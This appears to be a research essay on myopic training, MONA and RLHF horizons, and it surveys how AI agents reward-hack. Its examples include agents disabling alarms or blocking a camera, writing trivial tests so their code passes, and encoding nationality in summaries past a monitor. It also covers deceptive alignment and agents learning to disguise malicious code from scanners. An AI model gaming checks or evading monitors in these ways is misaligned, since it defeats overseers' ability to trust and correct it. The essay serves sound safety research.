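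Semi-myopia fixes one failure in the coding example but brings back another. An evaluator who missed the delayed cost of the quick patch will now see it and lower the patch's score from 4 to −2. But the same evaluator will give 10 to disabling the alarm, because the alarm is silent and the work appears sound. Farquhar and colleagues later described the extreme case, in which the evaluator watches everything that happens and calculates approval from the final reward. Myopic training then becomes equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

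### Training for the present and thinking about the future

Ngo and Shah agreed that a myopically trained model may still think ahead, and the equivalence gives one reason it would. An agent that receives ordinary rewards and an agent that receives the Q-function of those rewards as approval both do best by working out which action has the highest Q-value, and planning ahead is a good way to do that. The second agent gets its whole score immediately, but that score depends on expected future rewards, so foresight is just as useful to this agent as to the first.

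Hubinger cared more about what he called myopic cognition, in which the model itself doesn't aim at later results. He hoped this would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards. A model that deceives in this way gives up something now for a later gain. *Open Problems in Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and that nobody has defined myopic cognition precisely.

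The essay illustrates the difficulty with a button. Pressing it gives an agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it, but Hubinger and his co-author describe several ways in which it might not:

- The agent may believe that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, leaving it with 0.
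- In a variant, the penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If the chance that it is past step 1,000 is p, it expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains when p is above 10 per cent.
- The agent may simply have the goal of not pressing the button. It can pursue that goal without any thought for the future.

The first two cases require unusual reasoning, and a simple agent would just press the button. But an advanced model that doesn't know whether it is still in training could reason in the second way, and might behave deceptively because the possible benefit outweighs the downside.

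### An outer loop that brings the future back

Long-term incentives can also return through the training process, even if the agent does no sophisticated reasoning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news service can predict clicks more accurately by improving its model or by making its readers more predictable. The incentive to change the readers is hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

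One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but lowers the reward at the next step by one point. An agent that always defects averages −½ per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

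They then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners at once, while an outer loop regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a one-step horizon, but the population often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because they were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop copied them. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and when the outer loop selected more often.

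It appeared even when the outer loop selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated last time, so its present reward already includes the benefit. In a separate experiment without an outer loop, they found that this correlation can be enough by itself. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ at 0. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −½ for defecting twice and 0 for cooperating twice, which can make cooperation look as good as defection or better. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

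In a second test, a learner had to predict two numbers, and deliberately predicting one badly made the other easier to predict later. Ordinary training did not lead learners to use this strategy, but population-based training often did.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in small populations with selection at every step. The remedy didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster.

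These learners were tiny, and the researchers built the opportunities into the environments, so the results don't show how often large models would find similar ones. Still, setting γ to 0 isn't enough to establish a one-step horizon. A developer who trains several agents on approval and keeps the one with the best business results after a month is selecting for consequences over that month, even if no agent was rewarded for them.

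## What does training on short horizons prevent?

Ngo and Shah argued mostly from thought experiments. In 2025, Shah and six colleagues published experiments on the same question using MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They designed it for future agents that may find strategies their evaluators don't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues compare an evaluator's understanding to a spotlight. Much research on supervising capable AI tries to widen the spotlight, so that evaluators can judge more of what an agent does. MONA instead removes the agent's reason to act in ways evaluators don't understand. If that works, evaluators don't need to recognise bad behaviour of that kind.

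### The objective

Let r₀ be the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The three kinds of training look for the action with the highest expected value of different sums:

| Training | What the present action should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … |
| Myopic | r₀ |
| MONA | r₀ᴵ + r₀ᴬ (immediate reward plus approval) |

The training software needs little change. The agent still works through the whole task, but the software then splits the record into single steps and adds the evaluator's approval to each step's reward. An ordinary algorithm trains on each step as if it were a complete task.

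If approval equals the later reward that the best possible play would earn, a MONA agent does as well as the best long-horizon agent, for the same reason as the golfer with the right Q-values. Forecasts based on weaker play are useful too. Suppose the evaluator assumes that a mediocre golfer who uses only the putter will take over after the present stroke. The driver still gets the higher rating from the tee, because it leaves fewer putts. The agent chooses each later stroke by the same comparison, so it plays better than the putter-only golfer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent trained on accurate forecasts of an expert's results does at least as well as the expert, while perfect imitation would only equal the expert.

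### What the agent has reason to control

The main theorem about MONA uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its score.

In ordinary training, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the task. Each state affects a reward, and every reward counts towards the action's score, so the agent has an incentive to control all of these states and rewards. Under MONA, the action affects the future just as much, but later rewards don't count towards its score. The theorem shows that the agent then has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. In the earlier coding example, disabling the alarm would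 still make next month's results look better, but those results would add nothing to the score for disabling it.

An agent trained on short horizons has no incentive to flatter the evaluator this week to get lenient ratings next week. However, it still gains by making the evaluator think well of its present action, so it might put a misleading comment beside a careless patch.

The theorem covers the incentives that training creates, but an agent may also have goals from elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could reason about its own situation and take a single step that commits its later selves to those goals. The theorem also depends on the diagram matching the real training process. Semi-myopia and keeping only the agents with the best monthly results both add a path from later states to the present score.

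### Programs that pass their own tests

Two experiments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each task has two steps, and the agent receives a score after each one. MONA and ordinary training use the same scores, but ordinary training also credits the first step with the second score. MONA credits the first step only with the first score, which therefore serves as the approval.

In the first experiment, the agent reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes the program. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. Another model scores the tests for valid inputs and correct outputs, but ignores how well they cover the problem. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. This score counts ten times as much as the score for the tests. The set-up imitates projects too complex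 to check directly, where developers might rely on an agent to help define success.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, one agent used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in every test, so its program passed them all by returning the list unchanged. Later in training, the agents settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

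These tests were correct, so the agent lost nothing at the first step by making them useless. The length penalty even gave it an incentive to cheat, because leaving out the sorting command removed eight characters, each of which carried a penalty of 0.002 points.

The ordinary agents did better than the MONA agents on the scores used in training, but they did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back, where the MONA agents did much better. The MONA agents also tried writing trivial tests during training, but the easy pass came at the second step, so it didn't reinforce the choice of tests at the first step.

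The experiment is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave it something to learn, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

### Loan decisions that depended on nationality

The second experiment uses invented loan applications, which state the applicant's income, expenses, nationality and other details. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision 100 per cent of the time, while cash flow (whether income exceeds expenses) predicts it only 70 per cent of the time. The agent first writes a summary that should leave out nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. A monitor reads the summary and deducts up to one point for any reference to nationality.

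A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that relies on cash flow and ignores nationality can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

With five seeds for each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agents scored well above that. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 for both. To find out what the agents relied on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. Ordinary training had therefore made decisions depend on nationality despite the monitor.

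The penalty seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding references to nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. So if a monitor finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the decisions are fair.

The researchers also tested whether the hack needed the two steps to work together. They gave the agents' summaries to a copy of the model without this training and had it make the decisions. Early on, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary agent, so the summaries alone were enough to steer it. Later, the agent did considerably better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had adapted to each other. MONA removes the incentive for both forms of the hack, because the gain comes at the second step in each.

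A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training doesn't always find a profitable multi-step strategy for MONA to prevent.

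### Blocking the camera

For longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used the four-by-four grid with the camera mentioned earlier. It has two boxes, and the agent should push only one of them into the hole. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, each move deducts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2 points. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the total penalty for moving is at most 0.5 points, less than the second box earns.

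The researchers produced ideal approval by calculating how well an agent that already did the task as intended would do from each position. An agent trained on this approval with a one-step horizon pushed in one box and left the camera alone, while agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

The MONA agents might never have come across the hack, so the researchers ran another experiment starting with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA made it stop in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. This is good evidence that the incentive had changed. It is weaker evidence about whether people could supply suitable approval, because the ideal approval was derived from a solution to the task.

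### How good does the approval have to be?

The approval in the language-model experiments was far from complete. One scorer ignored test coverage, and the loan monitor considered only nationality. MONA still worked, but neither task required much foresight from the evaluator. The evaluator only had to avoid favouring bad tests or biased summaries. If the scorer had preferred simple tests, MONA would have rewarded the agent for writing them.

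In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the ideal approval. As the errors grew, the one-step agent behaved as intended less often. A longer horizon helped the agent complete the task, because more of the actual rewards counted, but too long a horizon led to hacking. Even with large errors, some horizon in between gave good performance without hacking.

The researchers could find that horizon because they could see when an agent blocked the camera. A developer who can't detect the hack wouldn't know where to stop. Demski also considered random errors relatively harmless, unlike one mistaken belief that affects many ratings.

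Bad approval can increase hacking, since agents with no approval were less likely to hack than agents with very noisy approval. But the agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

The weak learned evaluator mentioned earlier comes from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which the independent researcher Nathan Heath published in March 2026. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid with approval learned from examples. One of the evaluator's two simple models predicts the probability that an action is part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it is part of a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

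| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned evaluator | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published contrast but don't come from a new full run. The last row comes from Heath's small pilot experiments. The best of these runs had only 1,536 steps of experience, or about 30 full-length episodes, whereas the original runs had about a million steps. Heath ran most settings only once.

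The absence of hacking in the last row is therefore weak evidence of safety. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. More training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back. The result does show that an evaluator can seem safe only because its approval is too uninformative to teach the agent much.

### Choosing the horizon and the step

Basic MONA has a horizon of one step, but a developer can choose any horizon up to the whole task. Training counts the immediate rewards within the horizon and uses the evaluator's approval for everything after it. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable but also allows more multi-step hacks.

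There are exceptions, because a short-sighted agent can be lucky. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent with a one-step horizon earns a total of 91 points and one with a two-step horizon earns −91. This would happen if one path gave 1, 0 and 90 points, and the other gave 0, 9 and −100. The one-step agent takes the first path for the single point. The two-step agent takes the second for the 9 points and doesn't see the loss of 100. A short-sighted agent can also start a hack by chance. If the first part looks good on its own, a short horizon may be enough to find the rest.

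Rewards beyond the horizon can also affect an action indirectly. With a two-step horizon, the score for the first action includes the reward at the second step, which depends on the agent's second action. Training adjusts that second action partly for the reward at the third step. The third reward can therefore influence the first action, even though it isn't in the first action's score. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict but probably milder than that of ordinary training.

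How long a horizon is safe depends on how complicated the hack is. In one version of the grid, the number of boxes needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before agents started to hack. Nobody knows in advance how complicated the easiest hack will be, so the researchers recommend a conservative estimate.

The size of the step raises the same problem. A step has to be small enough to judge and short enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. A weak agent might still be allowed to do a lot of work in one step, but an agent far more capable than people might need very short steps, and how short is uncertain.

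Steps can be longer than a single click, though. In a discussion of agents that use computers, Shah suggested that one step might contain about 100 clicks. He also thought that such agents could tolerate some errors in approval. For instance, an evaluator who isn't paying attention might approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table. At the next step, the evaluator can see the wrong page and approve of going back, so the agent may be inefficient but can still book the table. This works when the evaluator can notice and undo a mistake, but not when an action does lasting damage or its harm appears much later.

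### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding experiment, the agent could read the tests at the second step, and some agents wrote programs that stored the expected output for each test in a long series of if-else statements. The length penalty made this a poor strategy in the end, but it had also encouraged the ordinary agents to write trivial programs.

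Farquhar and colleagues expect the remaining hacks to be easier to judge and less dangerous. Developers can limit the impact of any one action by choosing small enough steps, and the researchers think single-step hacks are more likely to produce useless behaviour than dangerous behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that obvious cheating is easy to catch. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by storing answers or editing the test files. A language model judge detected unambiguous cheating very effectively, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

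Less obvious hacks are harder to prevent. For example, when a chatbot endorses a user's mistaken belief, the evaluator may share that belief. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that a very powerful agent could still exploit an evaluator's approval, but it concludes that a short horizon greatly reduces the opportunities for hacking.

### Other ways to assign credit

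Later experiments with language models help to show which part of MONA matters, though they don't test MONA itself. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on text versions of small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, an agent should take a longer route around a forbidden square, but it is punished for taking the shortcut through the square only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut.

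Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this by assigning credit more precisely. Their first training method scored each attempt as a whole, and their second also compared different actions taken from the same state. The models learned the shortcut with both methods because they settled on it before discovering the safe route.

The second method assigned credit more precisely, but it didn't shorten the horizon, because it still counted later rewards. No evaluator judged the individual moves, either. Approval could have made the shortcut less attractive, but it couldn't have reinforced the safe route until a model tried it. MONA has the same limitation. An evaluator can foresee the value of an excellent action, but this has no effect if the agent never proposes it.

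Another remedy keeps the long horizon but changes how training combines the rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, discusses models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning. Training usually adds up the later grades, and the survey reports that this is a main cause of hacking. Using the lowest later grade instead reduces the problem substantially. If the grades are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, an agent can raise their sum by adding easy steps, but the lowest grade remains 0.2. But this wouldn't prevent an agent from disabling an alarm, because doing so can raise all the later grades, including the lowest.

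### Move 37 and the cost of MONA

In 2016, AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA, because a human evaluator wouldn't have foreseen its value. MONA discourages both harmful and excellent strategies when people can't understand them.

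In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy that scores highly might be a valuable discovery, or it might exploit a flaw in the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't reliably tell which. They also note that an agent could invent a strategy and explain why it would work, so MONA doesn't restrict agents to ideas that people would have had themselves.

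Training on short horizons is likely to reduce performance substantially wherever present results are a poor guide to later ones. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) examines pairs of positions from eight strategy games and finds that the current score misleads about long-term value in 8 to 68 per cent of them, depending on the game. An evaluator who relied on the score would often approve of the wrong move. To train a strong player with a one-step horizon, the evaluator would have to recognise moves whose benefits come much later.

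In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for current systems, which they considered too weak and too limited to low-stakes uses to justify its drawbacks. They advised developers to try monitoring agents for reward hacking and correcting it before using MONA. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

The MONA researchers worry that if developers rely on monitors for longer, agents may learn to evade them. They imagine an agent that is meant to earn money but starts sending emails containing malicious code, which a simple scanner catches. If developers then use the scanner's findings in ordinary training, the agent may learn to disguise the code instead of abandoning the scheme. The researchers compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, they argue, the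 agent wouldn't learn to disguise the code because the disguise wouldn't make the action seem more useful to the evaluator. That holds only if the scanner's findings don't affect the score for the same step. If they do, disguising the code raises the score immediately and becomes a single-step hack.

More recent evidence partly supports the advice to correct problems first. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents with tools exploit flaws in their tasks. Agents exploited flaws more often as tasks grew harder and chains of tasks grew longer, and some models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. But simple changes to make the environments more secure reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. Such repairs avoid the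 drawbacks of a short horizon, but they depend on developers finding the flaws, and MONA is intended for flaws they can't find.

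## How much foresight is there in ordinary human ratings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained the first widely used chatbots on people's ratings, usually has a one-step horizon even without MONA. But some versions of RLHF have a long horizon, and the versions differ in whether the rater or the training procedure has to look ahead.

### Rating a clip and rating an answer

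In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. From these choices, a neural network called a reward model learned to give every moment a reward. If the rewards in two clips add up to S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

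P = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

A lead of one point therefore means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. An ordinary algorithm then trained the agent to maximise the sum of these rewards over time. The raters only had to recognise something good when they saw it, and the agent learned during training which earlier actions had led to it.

Even so, the raters supplied some foresight. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. The raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their choices did better than an agent trained by a standard method on the game's score.

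In chatbot training, raters judge a whole answer instead of a clip. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, and training passes it back to the earlier ones, so the chatbot can learn to plan within an answer. But training doesn't pass the score for a later answer back to an earlier one. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe this setup as a decision problem with a horizon of 1. If an answer will cause confusion three messages later, training can discourage it for that reason only if the rater foresees the confusion.

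Shani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks the user for more details. A direct answer is usually better, but a question may be better if the chatbot doesn't know enough. A rater would find it hard to tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply.

### Why praise can make an agent walk in circles

Before chatbots, researchers often had a person watch an agent and press keys to reward or punish it. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that all earlier projects of this kind had discounted future rewards unusually heavily. The discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but researchers using human rewards had often set it to 0.7 or 0.75, and one method used 0.

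Their explanation begins with the fact that people praise more than they punish. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, including eight whose Tetris-playing agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each sensible step towards a goal five steps away, and the task ends when the agent gets there. If γ is 0.99, the agent can earn:

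- by finishing: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9
- by circling for ever at +1 per step: 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

To make finishing the better choice, the trainer would have to add a bonus of more than 99 to the last step.

An agent can prefer circling to finishing even if the trainer praises only some steps of the circle. If steps towards the goal earn +1 and steps away earn nothing, the agent can step back and forth forever and earn a discounted total of about 50. One step from the goal, finishing earns 1, while repeatedly stepping back and then forward earns γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62. An agent with γ at 0 compares only the 1 for stepping forward with the 0 for stepping back, so it reaches the goal. Unlike the far-sighted agent, it treats +1 as the trainer meant it, as a sign that the step was right.

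Knox and Stone tested this with 19 reward models, each learned from one person who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Agents got the worst possible result on all 19 models with γ at 1, and on 18 of them with γ at 0.99. Yet on all 19 models, agents collected more predicted human reward with γ at 1 than at 0.

Those 19 people had trained short-sighted agents, and they might have rewarded agents that looked further ahead differently. In a second experiment, people therefore trained agents with various discount factors (γ) to cross a small grid. These trainers could adapt to their agent, but success still fell as γ rose. Of the 42 reward models learned from them, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

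But short-sighted training requires the trainer to "micromanage" the agent. To avoid this, Knox and Stone changed the task so that an agent that reached the goal went back to the start and kept earning rewards instead of stopping. Agents with γ at 0.99 then learned the task well. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone called this the first successful use of a long horizon with human rewards.

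These agents seemed to learn where the goal was as well as how to get there. When the researchers blocked the shortest path after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ at 0.99 found another way, while none with γ below 0.9 did. Planning let those nine handle a situation the trainers hadn't anticipated. But the method worked because the grid was small enough for the agent to keep recalculating the value of every square. When the agent mostly updated the squares near it, as it would have to in a larger task, it tended to stay where it had already received praise.

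### Praise as a comparison

People's praise for an action depends on how the agent behaved earlier, although a reward should not. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw it cross the forbidden squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, all participants saw it take the roundabout route.

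Participants rated the dog's first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. This also explains why trainers give less praise as an agent improves, since an agent that always takes the best action does no better than usual by taking it again. However, participants gave −18.3 to a dog that repeated its usual route, which has an advantage of 0. They may have been comparing that route with the best one.

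The researchers designed COACH, an algorithm that uses feedback directly as an advantage and doesn't add up future feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, apply the same idea to comparisons of clips. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the agent starts five steps from its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away:

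| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible reward afterwards | Total | Shortfall from the best total (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −9 | 4 |

If two clips contain the same reward but the first leaves the agent in a better position, a rater who counted only the reward inside each clip would have no preference. Most people would choose the first, which means they are considering what comes after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues use the term regret for how far the behavior in a clip falls short of optimal, which they calculate by summing the advantages in the clip and reversing the sign. In earlier work, they found that regret explained people's choices better than the reward inside the clips did.

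### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The 2017 method assumes that people choose between clips by the reward within each one. If they instead choose by regret, the reward model learns advantages, which already take the future into account. The agent then plans ahead using these advantages as rewards, so foresight enters through both the ratings and the agent's planning.

This would do no harm if the advantages were exact. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 when measured against the best behaviour, and every worse action has a negative advantage. No loop can then earn more than 0, and the agent earns the most by taking the best action each time, whatever its discount factor.

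But comparisons between clips of equal length show only the difference between their total scores. Adding 1 to the score of every step leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, because both clips gain the same amount. The best action is then worth 1 instead of 0, and an agent with γ at 0.99 can once again earn 100 by never finishing. Subtracting 1 from every step instead makes the agent end the task as soon as it can, even if its job was to keep going.

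Knox and colleagues tested this in small grids with simulated preferences. They compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the result matched the researchers' prediction, which was based on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Showing raters what happens after a task has ended, when there is nothing more to gain, moved the best scores closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem. Taking the highest-scoring action at each step avoids the problem completely, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change which action scores highest.

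Chatbot training does roughly the same thing. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and several other chatbots effectively set γ to 0, even though conversations have many turns, and that nobody had explained why. This ignores everything after the current answer if the scores are rewards, but it is the right way to use them if they are advantages, because advantages already account for later consequences, just as a golfer with the right Q-values doesn't need to plan ahead.

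That would help explain why short-sighted training has produced such capable chatbots, but it doesn't show that the raters forecast well. At best, the reward model learns the advantage a rater believes an answer has, and seeing where a conversation is heading is much harder than seeing which way an agent is walking.

### Giving the planning back to the agent

If raters can't foresee how a conversation will go, developers can let it finish before anyone judges it. Shani and colleagues did this with simulated lessons, in which one language model taught a topic to another that played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as discussions rather than lectures. A third model compared complete lessons. For each thing the teacher said, training estimated the probability that the resulting lesson would win such a comparison. This estimate, a Q-function built from preferences, allows an early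 question about how the student likes to learn to get credit for a better lesson.

The researchers also trained teachers on judgments of single replies. They told the judge to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, so the foresight had to come from the judge. Both kinds of teacher then gave complete lessons. The judge preferred the lessons of the teacher trained on whole conversations 82 per cent of the time with the larger of two teacher models, but only 55 per cent of the time with the smaller one.

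Shani and colleagues suspect that the single-reply judgments were inaccurate because it is hard to tell how one reply will affect a whole lesson. However, the judge in this test applied the same standard used to train the whole-conversation teachers, which gave those teachers an advantage. All the judges were also language models, so the result doesn't measure how much foresight people have.

In this kind of training, the assistant needs a conversation partner. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in conversations of up to five exchanges with simulated users, scoring each conversation once, at the end. They asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants. An assistant trained with a language model that had only been told to act like a user beat the original assistant 51 per cent of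 the time, which is no detectable improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages beat the original 58 per cent of the time. An assistant rewarded for what happens later learns to anticipate the reactions it meets in training, and the first simulator's reactions were too unlike those of real people.

Newer methods combine judgments of whole conversations with judgments of single replies. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on rewards for whole conversations and adds coaching notes on individual replies, based on the simulated user's thoughts and reactions. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the assistant learns to maximise its average rating across all turns.

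An average like this still has a long horizon. Suppose an assistant can give five ordinary replies that users rate 7 each, or start with a reply they rate 5 that raises the next four ratings to 9. The second course averages 8.2, so multi-turn training favours it, whereas training on each rating separately favours the opening reply rated 7. The reply rated 5 may be a useful question about what the user needs, or it may be a remark that lowers the user's expectations or makes them less critical. The ratings would be the same in either case.

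### How MONA differs from RLHF

Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA very similar to ordinary chatbot training, since both train a model on approval of one response at a time. They think this already makes RLHF safer than training on the results of a whole conversation. They also cite the work on human feedback described above as evidence that such feedback often contains foresight, but note that this work wasn't mainly about reward hacking.

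Even so, Knox and Stone's loops fit the definition of a multi-step reward hack. Stepping away from the goal earns the agent nothing except the chance to be praised for stepping forward again. Training with a one-step horizon removes the incentive to step away, just as it removes the incentive to disable an alarm.

One difference is that MONA can also use rewards from the environment, such as test results, over a horizon the developer chooses. The researchers regard MONA with the shortest horizon as roughly equivalent to RLHF, and with the longest as ordinary reinforcement learning.

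MONA also explicitly asks the evaluator for a forecast, whereas a chatbot rater may choose the answer they prefer. Neither method prevents single-step hacks such as flattery, and with either one, the rater may be wrong about how an answer will turn out.

Finally, MONA restricts where the forecast can come from. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot whose training looks much like MONA. A model scores each possible reply by predicting 39 things the user might do later, such as reporting an insight or coming back within a few days. The chatbot then learns to prefer the replies with the best scores. Each reply gets its own score before the user responds, but the scoring model was trained on what earlier users did.

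Predictions of whether users would return were a poor guide by themselves, because they hardly differed from one reply to another. In simulations, choosing replies that users would agree with raised the predicted return rate more than using those predictions directly. But it also made users' messages shorter. Signs of distress fell too, which the researchers attribute to users revealing less. They therefore combined 26 signals, and in a live test the resulting chatbot kept more users over the long term.

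Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on observed results, and their warning applies here. A model trained on users' later behaviour can give a high score to any reply that tends to bring people back, even if nobody understands why it does.

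## Should the evaluator see what happened before judging?

Two research groups give opposite advice on this question. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should see an action's results before judging it, because evaluators who have to predict the results are easy to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues argue that approval must not depend on outcomes, because if it did, an agent could gain by arranging them. Each group reports experiments in which the kind of feedback the other recommends went wrong.

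### Two ways to value a conversation

Liang and colleagues study an AI that advises a person who then acts on the advice. The person's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards from what they do afterwards. Let EU(s, z) stand for the utility the person can expect if the world is in state s and they leave the conversation in state of mind z. An evaluator can then value the conversation in two ways:

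- Foresight value: the average of EU(s, z) when s follows b(s | z)
- Hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z) when s follows P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is what the person believes about the world after the conversation. P(s | w) is what a separate world model predicts from its own information w, which excludes the conversation.

The person's state of mind z appears in both values because it affects what they do next. The foresight value also depends on what the person believes about the world, which z affects too. An AI can therefore raise the foresight value either by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic, but only better advice raises the hindsight value.

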